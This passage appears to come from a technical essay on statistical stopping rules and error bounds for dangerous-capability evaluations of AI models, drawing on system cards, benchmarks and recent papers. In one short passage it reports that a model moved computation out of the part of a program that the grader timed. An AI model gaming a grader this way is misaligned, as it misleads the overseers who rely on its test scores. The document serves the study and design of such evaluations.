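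This guarantee, like that of the Besag-Clifford rule, is an average over models and does not limit the error for the particular model under test. Suppose an evaluator considers all rates from 0% to 100% equally likely and says "above" as soon as the posterior probability of a rate over 20% reaches 95%. A success on the first run raises this probability from 80% to 96% and ends the test. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% therefore gets a wrong "above" on its first run 20% of the time, and later runs add more chances of error. The Bayesian calculation is still correct, because among models drawn evenly from all rates, 96% of those that succeed on the first run have a rate over 20%.

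Some Bayesian tests do limit the error for each model. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses, averaging over the prior within each one. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that a test that rejects the null hypothesis when the Bayes factor reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly, even with early stopping. If the null hypothesis contains many rates, however, this holds only on average over the prior for those rates, which the paper calls a "semi-frequentist" guarantee. The spread-out bets described earlier avoid this weakness because they are a Bayes factor against a rate of exactly 20%, and the side-by-side argument extends their error bound to every other rate in the null hypothesis.

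Optstop's intervals have no such bound. In Pilditch's simulations with moderate differences between tasks, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. They never contained it when every task had a true rate of exactly 0% or 100%. With a 20% threshold, an interval that narrowly misses 0% is harmless, but one that misses a true rate just above 20% could lead an evaluator to clear a dangerous model. The interval also describes only the average rate of the tasks in the group, so it leaves out uncertainty about tasks outside the group. To reach a verdict with a stated error bound, an evaluator could use optstop to reduce repeats within tasks and a separate test to decide, provided that the test accounts for how optstop chose the runs.

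### Choosing the next task from earlier results

An evaluator can also use the results so far to decide which task to run next. Kher, Wu and colleagues do this in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) for a benchmark in which each prompt has its own success rate. They ask how many prompts have a rate above a common threshold, such as 90%, rather than whether the average rate does. In their test on GAIA, a web-search agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in a single run, but its success rate was probably above 90% on only about six of them.

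After each run, their method updates the probability that each prompt is above the threshold. It then works out which prompt's next run would most reduce the expected uncertainty about the total count. A prompt with 15 failures in 15 runs is a poor choice, because one more result would hardly change its classification. Kher and colleagues compared three ways of choosing:

- Greedy sampling uses the current best estimate of each prompt's rate to predict how useful another run would be.
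- Thompson sampling uses a rate drawn at random from each prompt's posterior, so it explores more.
- Round-robin sampling runs the prompts in turn, ignoring the results.

Greedy sampling needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than round-robin on GAIA and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two models, it needed fewer than half as many. It was also slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling.

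On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, neither adaptive method had a clear advantage at a threshold of 95%. The model refused most requests almost every time, but with a uniform prior, an evaluator needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the refusal rate is above 95%, compared with 13 for a threshold of 80%. At thresholds of 80% or lower, greedy sampling saved 54% to 84% of the runs.

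Running some tasks more often than others can badly distort a simple success rate. Suppose a model never solves ten of the 20 tasks and solves the other ten 40% of the time, so its average rate is 20%. If the evaluator runs each unsolved task five times and each of the others 15 times, about 60 of the 200 runs succeed. The pooled rate is then about 30%, although the average of the per-task rates is still about 20%. If the threshold lies between these two rates, a test that only counts successes is likely to place the model above it, and adding more runs in the same proportions would make that error more likely.

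*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from July 2026, combines active choice of questions with confidence sequences. The method starts with predictions based on older models' results on the same benchmark. At each step, it gives every question a probability of being selected and draws one. It then corrects the predicted average by adding the difference between that question's actual and predicted results, divided by the product of the number of questions in the benchmark and the drawn question's probability. On average, this correction cancels the error in the predicted average, so the confidence sequence stays valid even if the predictions are bad, as long as every question has some chance of being drawn.

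Bad predictions make the interval shrink more slowly. Very uneven probabilities do too, because they require the smaller bets mentioned earlier. With 20 tasks, an even draw gives each a 5% chance. If the evaluator lowers one task's chance to 1%, its result counts five times as much when that task is drawn. In simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was best in every setting, and drawing questions evenly was often competitive. With one of the two methods of building the interval, the rule designed for fast growth did much worse than even sampling, even though it used the true success probability of every question.

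These results favor dividing runs evenly among tasks in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a new model is most worrying if it can do what older models could not. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and finds that methods based on past results can lose their advantage when a new model is much better than its predecessors. It also notes that adaptive selection takes more rounds of testing and gives each model a different set of questions, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce.

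### When the evaluator searches for weaknesses

Skilled testers often pick or invent cases based on what they have just seen. If a model helps with one kind of network attack, they try more attacks of that kind. The share of successes then no longer estimates the success rate on any fixed population of cases, and it can't be corrected unless the probability of selecting each case is known.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* shows what such a search can still establish. It considers groups of cases that make up at least a certain share of all cases, such as 5%, and calls a group a failure mode if the model's average score on it is below a threshold. It then tests two opposed null hypotheses:

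- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on groups where the model scores below the threshold.

In a test for a dangerous capability, the model succeeding at a hazardous task would count as a "failure". The null hypothesis would be that the model's success rate is at most 20% on every sufficiently large group of tasks. Before each run, the auditor can choose any such group, and a gambler can bet that the model will succeed. If the hypothesis is true, no choice of group makes the bet profitable on average. So if the gambler turns $1 into $20, the auditor can conclude, with at most a 5% chance of error, that the model's success rate exceeds 20% on some group.

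Each case must be a new random draw from the chosen group. An auditor who finds one task the model can solve and repeats it 50 times learns about that task, but not about a group containing 5% of all tasks.

The same freedom to choose tasks would invalidate a claim that the overall rate is below 20%, because the auditor could keep choosing tasks that the model fails. Rejecting the auditor's null hypothesis therefore shows only that the model passed this particular audit. The paper proves that, as the budget grows without limit, passing would certify that the model has no failure modes if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find one whenever one exists.

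It also proves that before case m, no valid test can detect that the auditor's hypothesis is false with a probability higher than the test's permitted error rate. This is because earlier results cannot rule out that the strategy will find a failure mode on the last case in its budget. The method therefore bets against the model's hypothesis from the first case, but starts betting against the auditor's hypothesis only at case m. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so running both tests keeps the total chance of a wrong rejection at 5%.

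In simulations with science questions and a model given an artificial weakness in chemistry, an auditor who knew the weakness could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases. Strategies fixed in advance often missed it, and the model then frequently passed. The paper warns that readers could mistake such a pass for evidence of robustness. A better auditor needed more cases to pass a model without failure modes, because its search kept returning to the groups where the model scored worst.

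A second experiment used an AI system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the threshold of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to sample mostly from those with low agreement and showed that the system fell below the threshold in them.

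## What a finite budget can decide

Some models will be too close to the threshold to classify within a finite budget, however well an evaluator chooses and divides the runs.

### Why some tests must end without a verdict

Suppose a rule uses at most N independent runs, all with the same success rate p. Let A(p) be the chance that the test ends in "above" and B(p) the chance that it ends in "below". For an error bound ε under 50%, an evaluator would like three things at once:

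- A(p) is at most ε whenever p ≤ c;
- B(p) is at most ε whenever p > c;
- A(p) + B(p) = 1 for every p, so that every test ends in "above" or "below".

No rule achieves all three. As in the earlier argument about resampling risk, A and B have no jumps. Since B(p) is at most ε at every rate just above c, it is also at most ε at c. The first condition also limits A(c) to at most ε, so A(c) and B(c) add up to at most 2ε instead of 1. With ε = 5%, at least 90% of tests of a model at exactly 20% must end without a verdict, and the share is almost as high for models very close to 20%.

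Removing the cap on runs doesn't help much. Gandy and colleagues prove that no rule that satisfies both error conditions has a finite average number of runs at every rate.

That leaves three ways out:

- Accept a margin around the threshold, as in Wald's test, and give up the error bound for rates inside it.
- Allow the verdict "undecided", and give up the guarantee of an answer.
- Replace "above" and "below" with claims whose ranges overlap, so that at every rate at least one claim is true with room to spare.

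None of these lets an evaluator tell which side of the threshold a model at 20.1% is on. They differ in what the evaluator reports about such a model.

Several recent testing tools allow an undecided result. *AgentAssay* (2026), for AI agents, returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". In its worked example, which has a threshold of 85%, the verdict after 50 runs is "inconclusive" because the lower end of the interval is 78.9%, while 200 runs with 90% successes give "pass". The interval is not adjusted for repeated looks, however, so an evaluator who checks at 50 runs and again at 200 has two chances of error. *ParEvalLayer* (2026), which compares two agent systems, separates "continue", which requests more results, from "abstain", which means the budget ran out before there was enough evidence. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking the software that optimizes neural networks, splits its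 error allowance over all planned looks, which widens the intervals and can lead to more abstentions. *BARS* (2026) can also abstain, depending on the budget and how hard the question has turned out to be, and it limits the chance of abstaining by mistake.

### What 200 runs can settle

The lower bound derived in the section on Gandy's boundaries shows how quickly the number of runs needed rises near the threshold. The second column below gives that bound for c = 20% and 5% errors. The other two columns give the chance that a test that checks the results only once, at the end, returns "below".

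| True success rate | Fewest runs needed on average | Chance of "below", 200 independent runs | Chance of "below", 36 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 10% | 72 | 99% | 51% |
| 15% | 316 | 55% | 19% |
| 18% | 2,065 | 16% | 9% |

The test returns "below" at 30 or fewer successes in 200 runs, or at three or fewer in 36. (The second cut-off has a 5.2% chance of error at the threshold, slightly over the allowance.)

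Sequential rules save runs on easy cases, but none with the same maximum and the same chance of error at 20% can improve on these percentages. Anyone could make all 200 runs and apply the sequential rule to the record afterwards, so the rule is one way of sorting 200-run records into verdicts. The best way to sort them, by a classical result of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to say "below" for the lowest counts.

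With 200 independent runs, the evaluator has at least a 95% chance of reaching the right verdict if the true rate is below about 11% or above about 30%. With 36 independent runs, the rate must be below about 4% or above about 46% for the same chance. The running example is closer to the second case, since its 200 runs are equivalent to about 36 independent ones if the intraclass correlation is 0.5. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the planned budget would often fail to clear a model with a true rate of 10%, half the threshold.

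### Verdicts that overlap

Gandy and colleagues developed the third way out for the star ratings that statistical software prints next to p-values: three stars up to 0.1%, two up to 1%, one up to 5% and none above that. They call these ranges "buckets". Because the buckets meet only at their edges, an exact p-value close to an edge can take arbitrarily many draws to place in a bucket. They therefore add three buckets that straddle the edges: 0.05% to 0.2%, 0.8% to 1.2%, and 4.5% to 5.5%.

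The analyst computes a confidence sequence and stops as soon as the interval fits inside one bucket. If it fits only inside the bucket from 0.05% to 0.2%, the analyst reports two stars and a tilde, meaning that the p-value is under 1%, subject to the chosen error bound, and possibly under 0.1%. Sampling always ends, because after enough draws every interval is narrower than the smallest gap between edges. The interval can then contain at most one edge, and some bucket extends far enough on both sides of that edge to hold the whole interval.

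The tilde verdicts are common only for a narrow range of p-values. With Gandy's boundaries, the average number of draws stayed within roughly twice the theoretical minimum for the three distributions of p-values tested in the paper. The paper acknowledges that its choice of buckets is essentially arbitrary. Its first version, from March 2017, had a bucket from 3% to 10% where the final one has 4.5% to 5.5%. A wider bucket needs fewer draws but locates the p-value less precisely.

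Among other ways of choosing buckets, they suggest matching the precision of a test with a fixed number of draws. In the running example, with 200 independent runs and one look at the end, this gives three verdicts.

| Successes in 200 runs | Verdict | Highest chance of this verdict when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | the rate is at most 20% | 4.3% |
| 31 to 49 | the rate is between 11% and 31% | 3.2% |
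| 50 to 200 | the rate is above 20% | 4.9% |

Every test ends in one of the three verdicts, and the chance that the verdict is false is under 5% at any true rate. The counts are the same as in the fixed test from the first section, so the middle verdict needs no extra runs. It replaces "undecided" with a claim that somebody could later prove wrong. That seems clearly better for the reader of an evaluation, who learns that the model probably doesn't succeed half the time and probably isn't harmless either.

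The middle bucket has to be wider if the evaluator may stop after any run. With Robbins's intervals, it would have to extend from just under 5% to about 41% to guarantee an answer by run 200. With 36 independent runs analyzed only once, at the end, it would extend from about 4% to 46%, so a result in that bucket would rule out very little.

### How many models a budget leaves unresolved

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the share of models that an evaluator can place above or below a threshold on a given budget. The paper is mainly about experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, but one of its supplementary results covers any success rate and any threshold.

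The proof starts from the chance π of reaching the right verdict within B runs. If the rule's error bound is ε, then

D(π, ε) ≤ B × D(p, c),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used in Gandy's lower bound. The right side is the information that B runs provide for telling p from c, and the left side is the information in a verdict that is right with probability π. Close to the threshold, D(p, c) is about (p − c)²/(2c(1 − c)). Solving for the distance gives a band around c in which no rule can reach the chance π. If f is the density of models' true rates at the threshold, the share of models in the band is at least about

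2f × √(2c(1 − c) × D(π, ε)/B).

Suppose the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so f = 1. For π = 50% and ε = 5%, D(π, ε) is 0.83. With 200 runs, at least about 7% of models have less than an even chance of the right verdict. Under the fixed test with 200 runs, just under 10% do, so the limit is not far from what an evaluator can achieve.

Because B is under a square root, quadrupling the number of runs only halves the share. The share is about 17% with 36 runs and 3.6% with 800, and reducing it to 1% would take about 10,600 runs per model.

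These figures assume independent runs with a constant success rate, and a density of true rates that is continuous and positive at the threshold. The formula is exact only in the limit of large budgets, so the figure for 36 runs is especially rough. The density probably matters most, and nobody knows it. It could be high near the threshold, because evaluators may well test most carefully when a series of models is approaching it. If half of the tested models had rates spread evenly between 15% and 25%, f would be 5, and 200 runs would leave at least about 36% of all the models without an even chance of the right verdict.

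A few close cases can therefore use up most of a testing budget. He et al. calculated the minimum amount of testing needed to establish 1,199 true claims about versions of a small language model. Each claim was that a small set of the network's parts passes a success-rate threshold. The 1% of claims that needed the most testing accounted for 54% of the total.

They also found that a pilot can predict how many trials a claim will need. For seven larger models, they estimated the success rates, wrote down the predicted number of trials for each claim, and only then ran the tests. They established 220 of 223 claims, and the number of trials fell within the predicted 80% range in 89% of cases. An evaluator could use a pilot to check whether 200 runs have a reasonable chance of settling the question and, if not, plan from the start for a wider bucket or more runs.

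### When no run succeeds

Evaluations for dangerous capabilities often end with no successes. At a success rate of p, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound is 1.5% for 200 failures, 0.57% for 520, and 0.14% for 2,100.

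The rule of three assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. It also holds if the evaluator can stop at any time, provided they claim an upper bound only when every run has failed and claim nothing after a first success. In betting terms, this evaluator stakes everything on each run failing. An evaluator who wants to keep testing after a success needs a confidence sequence. Robbins's confidence sequence gives an upper bound of 4.1% after 200 failures.

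Shared tasks weaken a clean sheet much more. If the 200 failures come from ten runs on each of 20 tasks, the upper bound for the population of tasks depends on how success rates vary between tasks:

- 1.5% if they don't vary at all;
- 5.0% under a beta-binomial model with an intraclass correlation of 0.5;
- 13.9% if the model always solves a task or never does.

All three are under 20%, so no successes on 20 independently drawn tasks supports "below" in the running example, even in the worst case. With a threshold of 10%, the verdict would remain undecided. Kaur warns against putting the effective number of runs into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. In this example, doing so would give 8%, whereas the beta-binomial model gives 5%.

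Sampled runs always give an upper bound on the harm rate, but how useful that bound is depends on how rare the hazard is. Kaur asks how strongly a set of runs with no harm favors a harm rate of half the stated value over the stated value itself.

| Harm rate | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to lower the odds tenfold | Clean prompts needed to lower them a hundredfold |
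|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Detecting no harm on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, lowers the odds of a 1% harm rate by a factor of about 14. For a rate of 0.01%, the factor is only 1.03, which is practically no evidence. If 100,000 independent prompts are the most that anyone can run, detecting no harm on all of them cannot even halve the odds of a harm rate below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that for hazards this rare, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not say that any particular hazard is this rare, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured.

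At a threshold of 20%, by contrast, seeing only failures is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. By the same formula, 20 failures with no successes lower the odds of a 20% success rate against a 10% rate about tenfold, and 40 lower them about a hundredfold.

Kaur also says that above a harm rate of about 0.13%, finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than finding one. This is less striking than it sounds, because both results can be evidence of safety. At a harm rate of 1%, for example, one would expect about five harmful outputs, so finding only one also favors a lower rate, though less strongly than finding none.

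Evaluators can use fewer runs if their test separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. If a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Fixed prompts would need about 4,400 runs without a harmful result to match this when distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the team would succeed against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, even five failed campaigns would cut the odds by less than a factor of nine. The evaluator has to measure the team's success rate against dangerous models on a reference model known to have the capability, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this rate. A campaign of a hundred linked attempts counts as only one trial.

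Testing that finds no failures may also miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the "missing mass", the total probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared in testing. The bound holds at any stopping time, so a developer can keep testing until it is low enough.

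### Two evaluations that ended undecided

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 AI models on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidizes. Its stopping rule has the same form as the rules discussed here, although the capability it tests is not dangerous. Before running any model, Epstein wrote down that the leading model would "fail" if its whole 95% interval lay below a threshold and "clear the bar" if the whole interval lay above it. Otherwise, the benchmark would need more questions.

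The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The result was undecided because the interval contains the 95% threshold. Epstein had raised the threshold from 90% after seeing earlier results, but the interval also contains 90%. He estimates that about 350 questions would place the whole interval below 95% if the score stayed at 92.7%. A model with a true rate of 92.7% would score higher than that about half the time, so 350 questions might not settle the result. By Gandy's lower bound, a rule that always reaches a verdict with a 5% error rate would need at least 540 questions on average for a model with this true rate.

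The verdict was also sensitive to individual answer keys. If two of the answers marked correct were wrong, the model would have "failed", while passing would have required at least 136 correct answers out of 137. Epstein had just found that one key followed an outdated guideline. His rule also sets no maximum number of questions, and he acknowledges that checking the result repeatedly as he adds more would inflate the error rate. A confidence sequence would prevent that inflation.

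*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies ways for an AI agent to recover from a failure partway through a task, such as trying again or handing over to another agent. Its test picks the action with the highest success rate, or abstains if the evidence is too weak. In simulations with a gap of 40 percentage points between actions, the test found the best one 40.5% of the time with 64 runs per action and 97.9% of the time with 128. With a gap of 6 points, it found the best one less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action.

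This is partly because the test uses a cautious bound. With three actions and a 5% error level, the test requires an observed gap of about 14 points at 512 runs, while real gaps between recovery actions are often 5 to 10 points. In a pilot with 32 runs per action, no comparison remained settled after Xu and colleagues corrected for making several comparisons at once. A sharper test would need fewer runs, but no test could settle an exact tie, for the same reason that no rule can settle a rate exactly at the threshold.

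### What to do after "undecided"

An evaluator can leave the verdict open, but the developer still has to release the model or hold it back. Someone should therefore decide before the first run what happens if the verdict is "undecided".

When missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, there is a strong case for treating an undecided result as "above". If all rates from 0% to 100% were equally likely before the fixed test of 200 independent runs, the probability that the rate is above 20% is 53% after 40 successes. After 31, the lowest undecided count, it is still 6%, or odds of about 1 to 16. By Kaur's rule, the developer should then release the model only if a missed danger is at most 16 times as bad as a needless delay. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should release the model only after 26 or fewer successes, even though the test gives "below" for up to 30.

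Incentives also favor having "undecided" trigger safeguards, because the developer of a safe model then has a reason to pay for more tasks and better measurements. If developers could release a model after "undecided", the easiest way to get permission would be to run a short test with few tasks.

This default also keeps the most important guarantee. The developer releases a model without safeguards only after a "below" result, so a model above the threshold is released that way at most 5% of the time. But needless safeguards are no longer limited to 5%. With 200 independent runs, a model with a true rate of 15% would get them 45% of the time, and one at 18% would get them 84% of the time. With 36 runs, even a model at 10% would get them about half the time. If a developer needed "below" on ten independent tests of that size, a model at 10% on each would pass all ten about once in 900 attempts.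 If nearly every model triggers safeguards, the test doesn't show which models are dangerous, and developers may start to treat it as a formality.

The default may also tempt a developer to keep adding runs until the verdict is "below", which is safe only if the test stays valid whenever the developer chooses to stop.

If "undecided" and "above" lead to the same action, the evaluator can save runs by stopping once the test can no longer return "below". In the fixed test, this happens at the 31st success, which takes about 103 runs on average at a true rate of 30%. The evaluator should then report "not shown to be below 20%" rather than "above 20%", because readers might take the second as proof that the model has the capability.

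But the two verdicts can lead to different actions. A developer could release an undecided model to a limited group of users, with closer monitoring, while the evaluator tests it on new tasks. The middle category makes this compromise easier to judge, because "between 11% and 31%" and "between 4% and 46%" would both be "undecided" under the old rule, even though they allow for very different levels of danger.

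## From a success rate to a capability threshold

The running example has a threshold of 20%, but developers define dangerous-capability thresholds by what a model could help someone do in the real world, not by success rates. An evaluator has to choose tasks that represent that description and decide what success rate on them would be worrying. A mistake in that step can matter far more than a 5% sampling error.

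### What the thresholds say

Developers publish a "system card" with each major model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known kind of weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the few specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. A further threshold concerns AI that speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, because the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI and the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

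The wording of these thresholds changes, so a success rate chosen to match one version may not suit the next. In April, CB-2 still meant giving "significant help" to groups developing such weapons, and Anthropic acknowledged that many models already did so on a literal reading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

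OpenAI rates its models "High" or "Critical" in several categories, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for each level in biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement but placed GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, below that level. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

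Evidence of that kind hardly needs a stopping rule. If the question is whether a model can ever break into a well-defended product, the threshold success rate is close to zero. One verified exploit is then enough to conclude "above", but no practical number of failed runs would justify "below".

Anthropic has also changed what a verdict leads to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. A wrong verdict would therefore have led directly to a wrong action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April that the company gave only to selected partners, says that version 3 of the policy puts less emphasis on whether a given test can "rule in" or "rule out" a crossing and more on an overall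 assessment of risk, which also considers safeguards. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective since July, includes a section on how outsiders review these assessments.

If the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, Anthropic may go into less detail on whether the model crosses it. The April card acknowledges that it is hard to be confident either way about CB-1, and Anthropic applies the safeguards regardless. The previous section recommended this default for an "undecided" verdict, but it also means that nobody has to determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

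### Pass marks for individual tests

Many of the tests behind these judgements do have numerical pass marks, and the table shows several from the Mythos Preview card. A result past the mark counts as a sign of notable capability, not proof that the model has crossed a threshold.

| Test | Pass mark | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | score above 0.80 | no number in the description | 0.81 and 0.94 |
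| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | no number in the description | 0.574 |
| Writing a virology protocol | fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, on average | 12 people using the model | 4.3 failures |
| Designing biological sequences | average above the 75th percentile of 57 people; a second mark at the best person's score | 8 attempts | passed the first mark only |
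| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | for CB-1, a median of at least 2; for CB-2, a 4 from at least a third of experts and no fewer than three | more than a dozen experts | median of 2, no 4s |

Neither the April nor the September card mentions a stopping rule or an error bound when describing the automated virology tests. The omission matters most for the long tasks. On the first of these, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, so the two models fell on opposite sides of the mark. If these scores were shares of successful runs, a fixed-length test would need about 4,300 independent runs to tell a true rate of 79% from one of 81% with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The number may be lower if the scores include partial credit, because such scores usually vary less. Which side of the mark a model fell on made little difference in this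 case, since Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway.

Each expert rating can also be treated as a run. On a panel of 15, five ratings of 4 would reach the mark for CB-2. If exactly a third of all comparable experts would give a 4, such a panel would still fall short 40% of the time. The actual result was much clearer, because none of the 13 experts gave a 4. If a third of such experts would give one, and the ratings were independent, the chance of that result would be 0.5%. A small panel can therefore settle a clear case, provided its members are typical of the experts in question and do not influence one another.

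Anthropic used to give models a set of AI research tasks and treat failure as evidence that a model could not greatly accelerate research. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the marks for top human performance on these tasks. Such a test is "saturated", meaning that it can no longer be used to show that a model is below the threshold, and more runs would not help.

Anthropic instead relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model. In a survey of 18 people, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. One answer in 18 is statistically compatible with up to about 24% of all staff holding that view, and even a precise figure would measure opinion rather than capability. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reviewed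 Anthropic's February risk report and found that an earlier survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

### Reporting the highest of several scores

Anthropic runs its automated biology tests on several snapshots of the model saved at different points in training, and on a version without harmlessness safeguards. For each test, the Mythos Preview card reports the highest score across the snapshots as an estimate of the most the model can do.

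The highest of several scores tends to overestimate the true rate because each score is partly luck. If five snapshots all have a true rate of 20% and each gets 200 independent runs, the highest observed rate will be about 23% on average. The table uses the fixed test from the first section, which returns "above" for at least 50 successes and "below" for at most 30.

| True rate of all five snapshots | Verdict | Chance with one snapshot | Chance with the highest of five |
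|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | "above", wrongly | 4.9% | 22% |
| just over 20% | "below", wrongly | 4.3% | below 0.001% |
| 15% | "below", correctly | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | "below", correctly | 99% | 95% |

Taking the highest score makes a missed danger much less likely and a false alarm much more likely. This errs in the right direction if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. But models moderately below the threshold will almost never get a clear "below" result.

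To keep false alarms at 5%, an evaluator can apply the Bonferroni correction and require 55 successes instead of 50. Or the evaluator can use one batch of runs to choose the strongest snapshot and a fresh batch to test it, which removes the inflation. The verdict "below" needs no correction, because every snapshot has to meet the cut-off for that verdict.

The extra protection against missed dangers mostly disappears if all five snapshots attempt the same 20 tasks. If those tasks happen to be unusually hard for this kind of model, all five scores will be too low. In the extreme case, where each task is all-or-nothing and every snapshot solves the same ones, the five scores are identical, so using the highest adds no protection.

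Scoring a model by its best single run is different because the result depends directly on the number of runs. For example, after finishing a task to make a program faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded a new best that was about two standard deviations better than typical. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, 160 repeats would produce three or four such results by chance on average. A pass mark for the best run therefore has to specify a fixed number of runs.

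The top-scoring runs are also the most likely to contain faults or cheating. In one of the AI research tests, Mythos Preview moved the computation out of the part of the program that the grader timed. Anthropic excluded runs with such problems and had people check every highest-scoring run.

### From one attempt to many

The success rate p describes one attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

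1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A model with a true rate of 10% would probably get the verdict "below" in the running example, but it would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At a true rate of 20%, that chance is 89%. The formula assumes that the attacker can recognize a success and that a failure has no consequences. The second assumption is too pessimistic for some attacks, because a failed break-in may alert the defenders.

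Suppose the developer wants an attacker with K attempts to have at most a 20% chance of success. The evaluator then has to test against a per-attempt success rate of 1 − 0.8^(1/K), which is 2.2% for ten attempts and 0.22% for a hundred. If every run fails, ruling out a 20% rate takes 14 runs, ruling out 2.2% takes 135, and ruling out 0.22% takes 1,343. If all 200 runs in the full budget are independent and fail, they support the developer's 20% limit for an attacker with at most 14 attempts.

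The calculation changes if the attacker keeps trying the same task and tasks differ in difficulty. If θ is the success rate on a particular task, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is one minus the average of (1 − θ)ᴷ over tasks. This chance is never higher than the independent formula gives for the same average rate, because differences in difficulty make long series of failures more likely. The table shows the average rate at which the chance reaches 20%.

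| Attempts on one task | Independent attempts | Beta-binomial, correlation 0.5 | All-or-nothing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.22% | 4.3% | 20% |

Which column applies depends on the attacker as much as on the model. An attacker who wants to get into one particular company's network faces the same task on every attempt. If any network will do, the attacker can pick a new target after each failure, and the first column applies however much the targets differ.

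For an attacker with a single target, the evaluator can avoid the conversion by testing the whole series of attempts. Ten runs on one task count as one trial of a ten-attempt attack. If the model fails all ten runs on each of 20 randomly drawn tasks, that is 20 trials without a success, and the chance of solving a new task within ten attempts is at most 13.9%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds whatever the correlation between runs on the same task, whereas the bound for a single attempt depended on that correlation.

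Ten runs per task therefore help to support a claim about ten attempts on one target, a benefit that the precision formula leaves out. Claims about more attempts than there were runs per task again require assumptions. With no successes in the same runs, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 14% if tasks are all-or-nothing, 23% under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5, and 78% if all tasks are equally hard.

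### Milestones and what a failure erases

Many hazardous tasks have several steps, and a model may almost never complete them all in one run. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore divided such tasks into milestones. They ran the model ten times on each milestone, starting each run as if the model had already completed the earlier ones. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models each failed all 40 runs.

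Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what such a clean sheet shows about an attacker who keeps trying. They count every try at a single milestone as one attempt. The answer depends on what the model loses when it fails:

- Under "full reset", any failure sends the model back to the beginning, so it has to pass all four milestones in a row.
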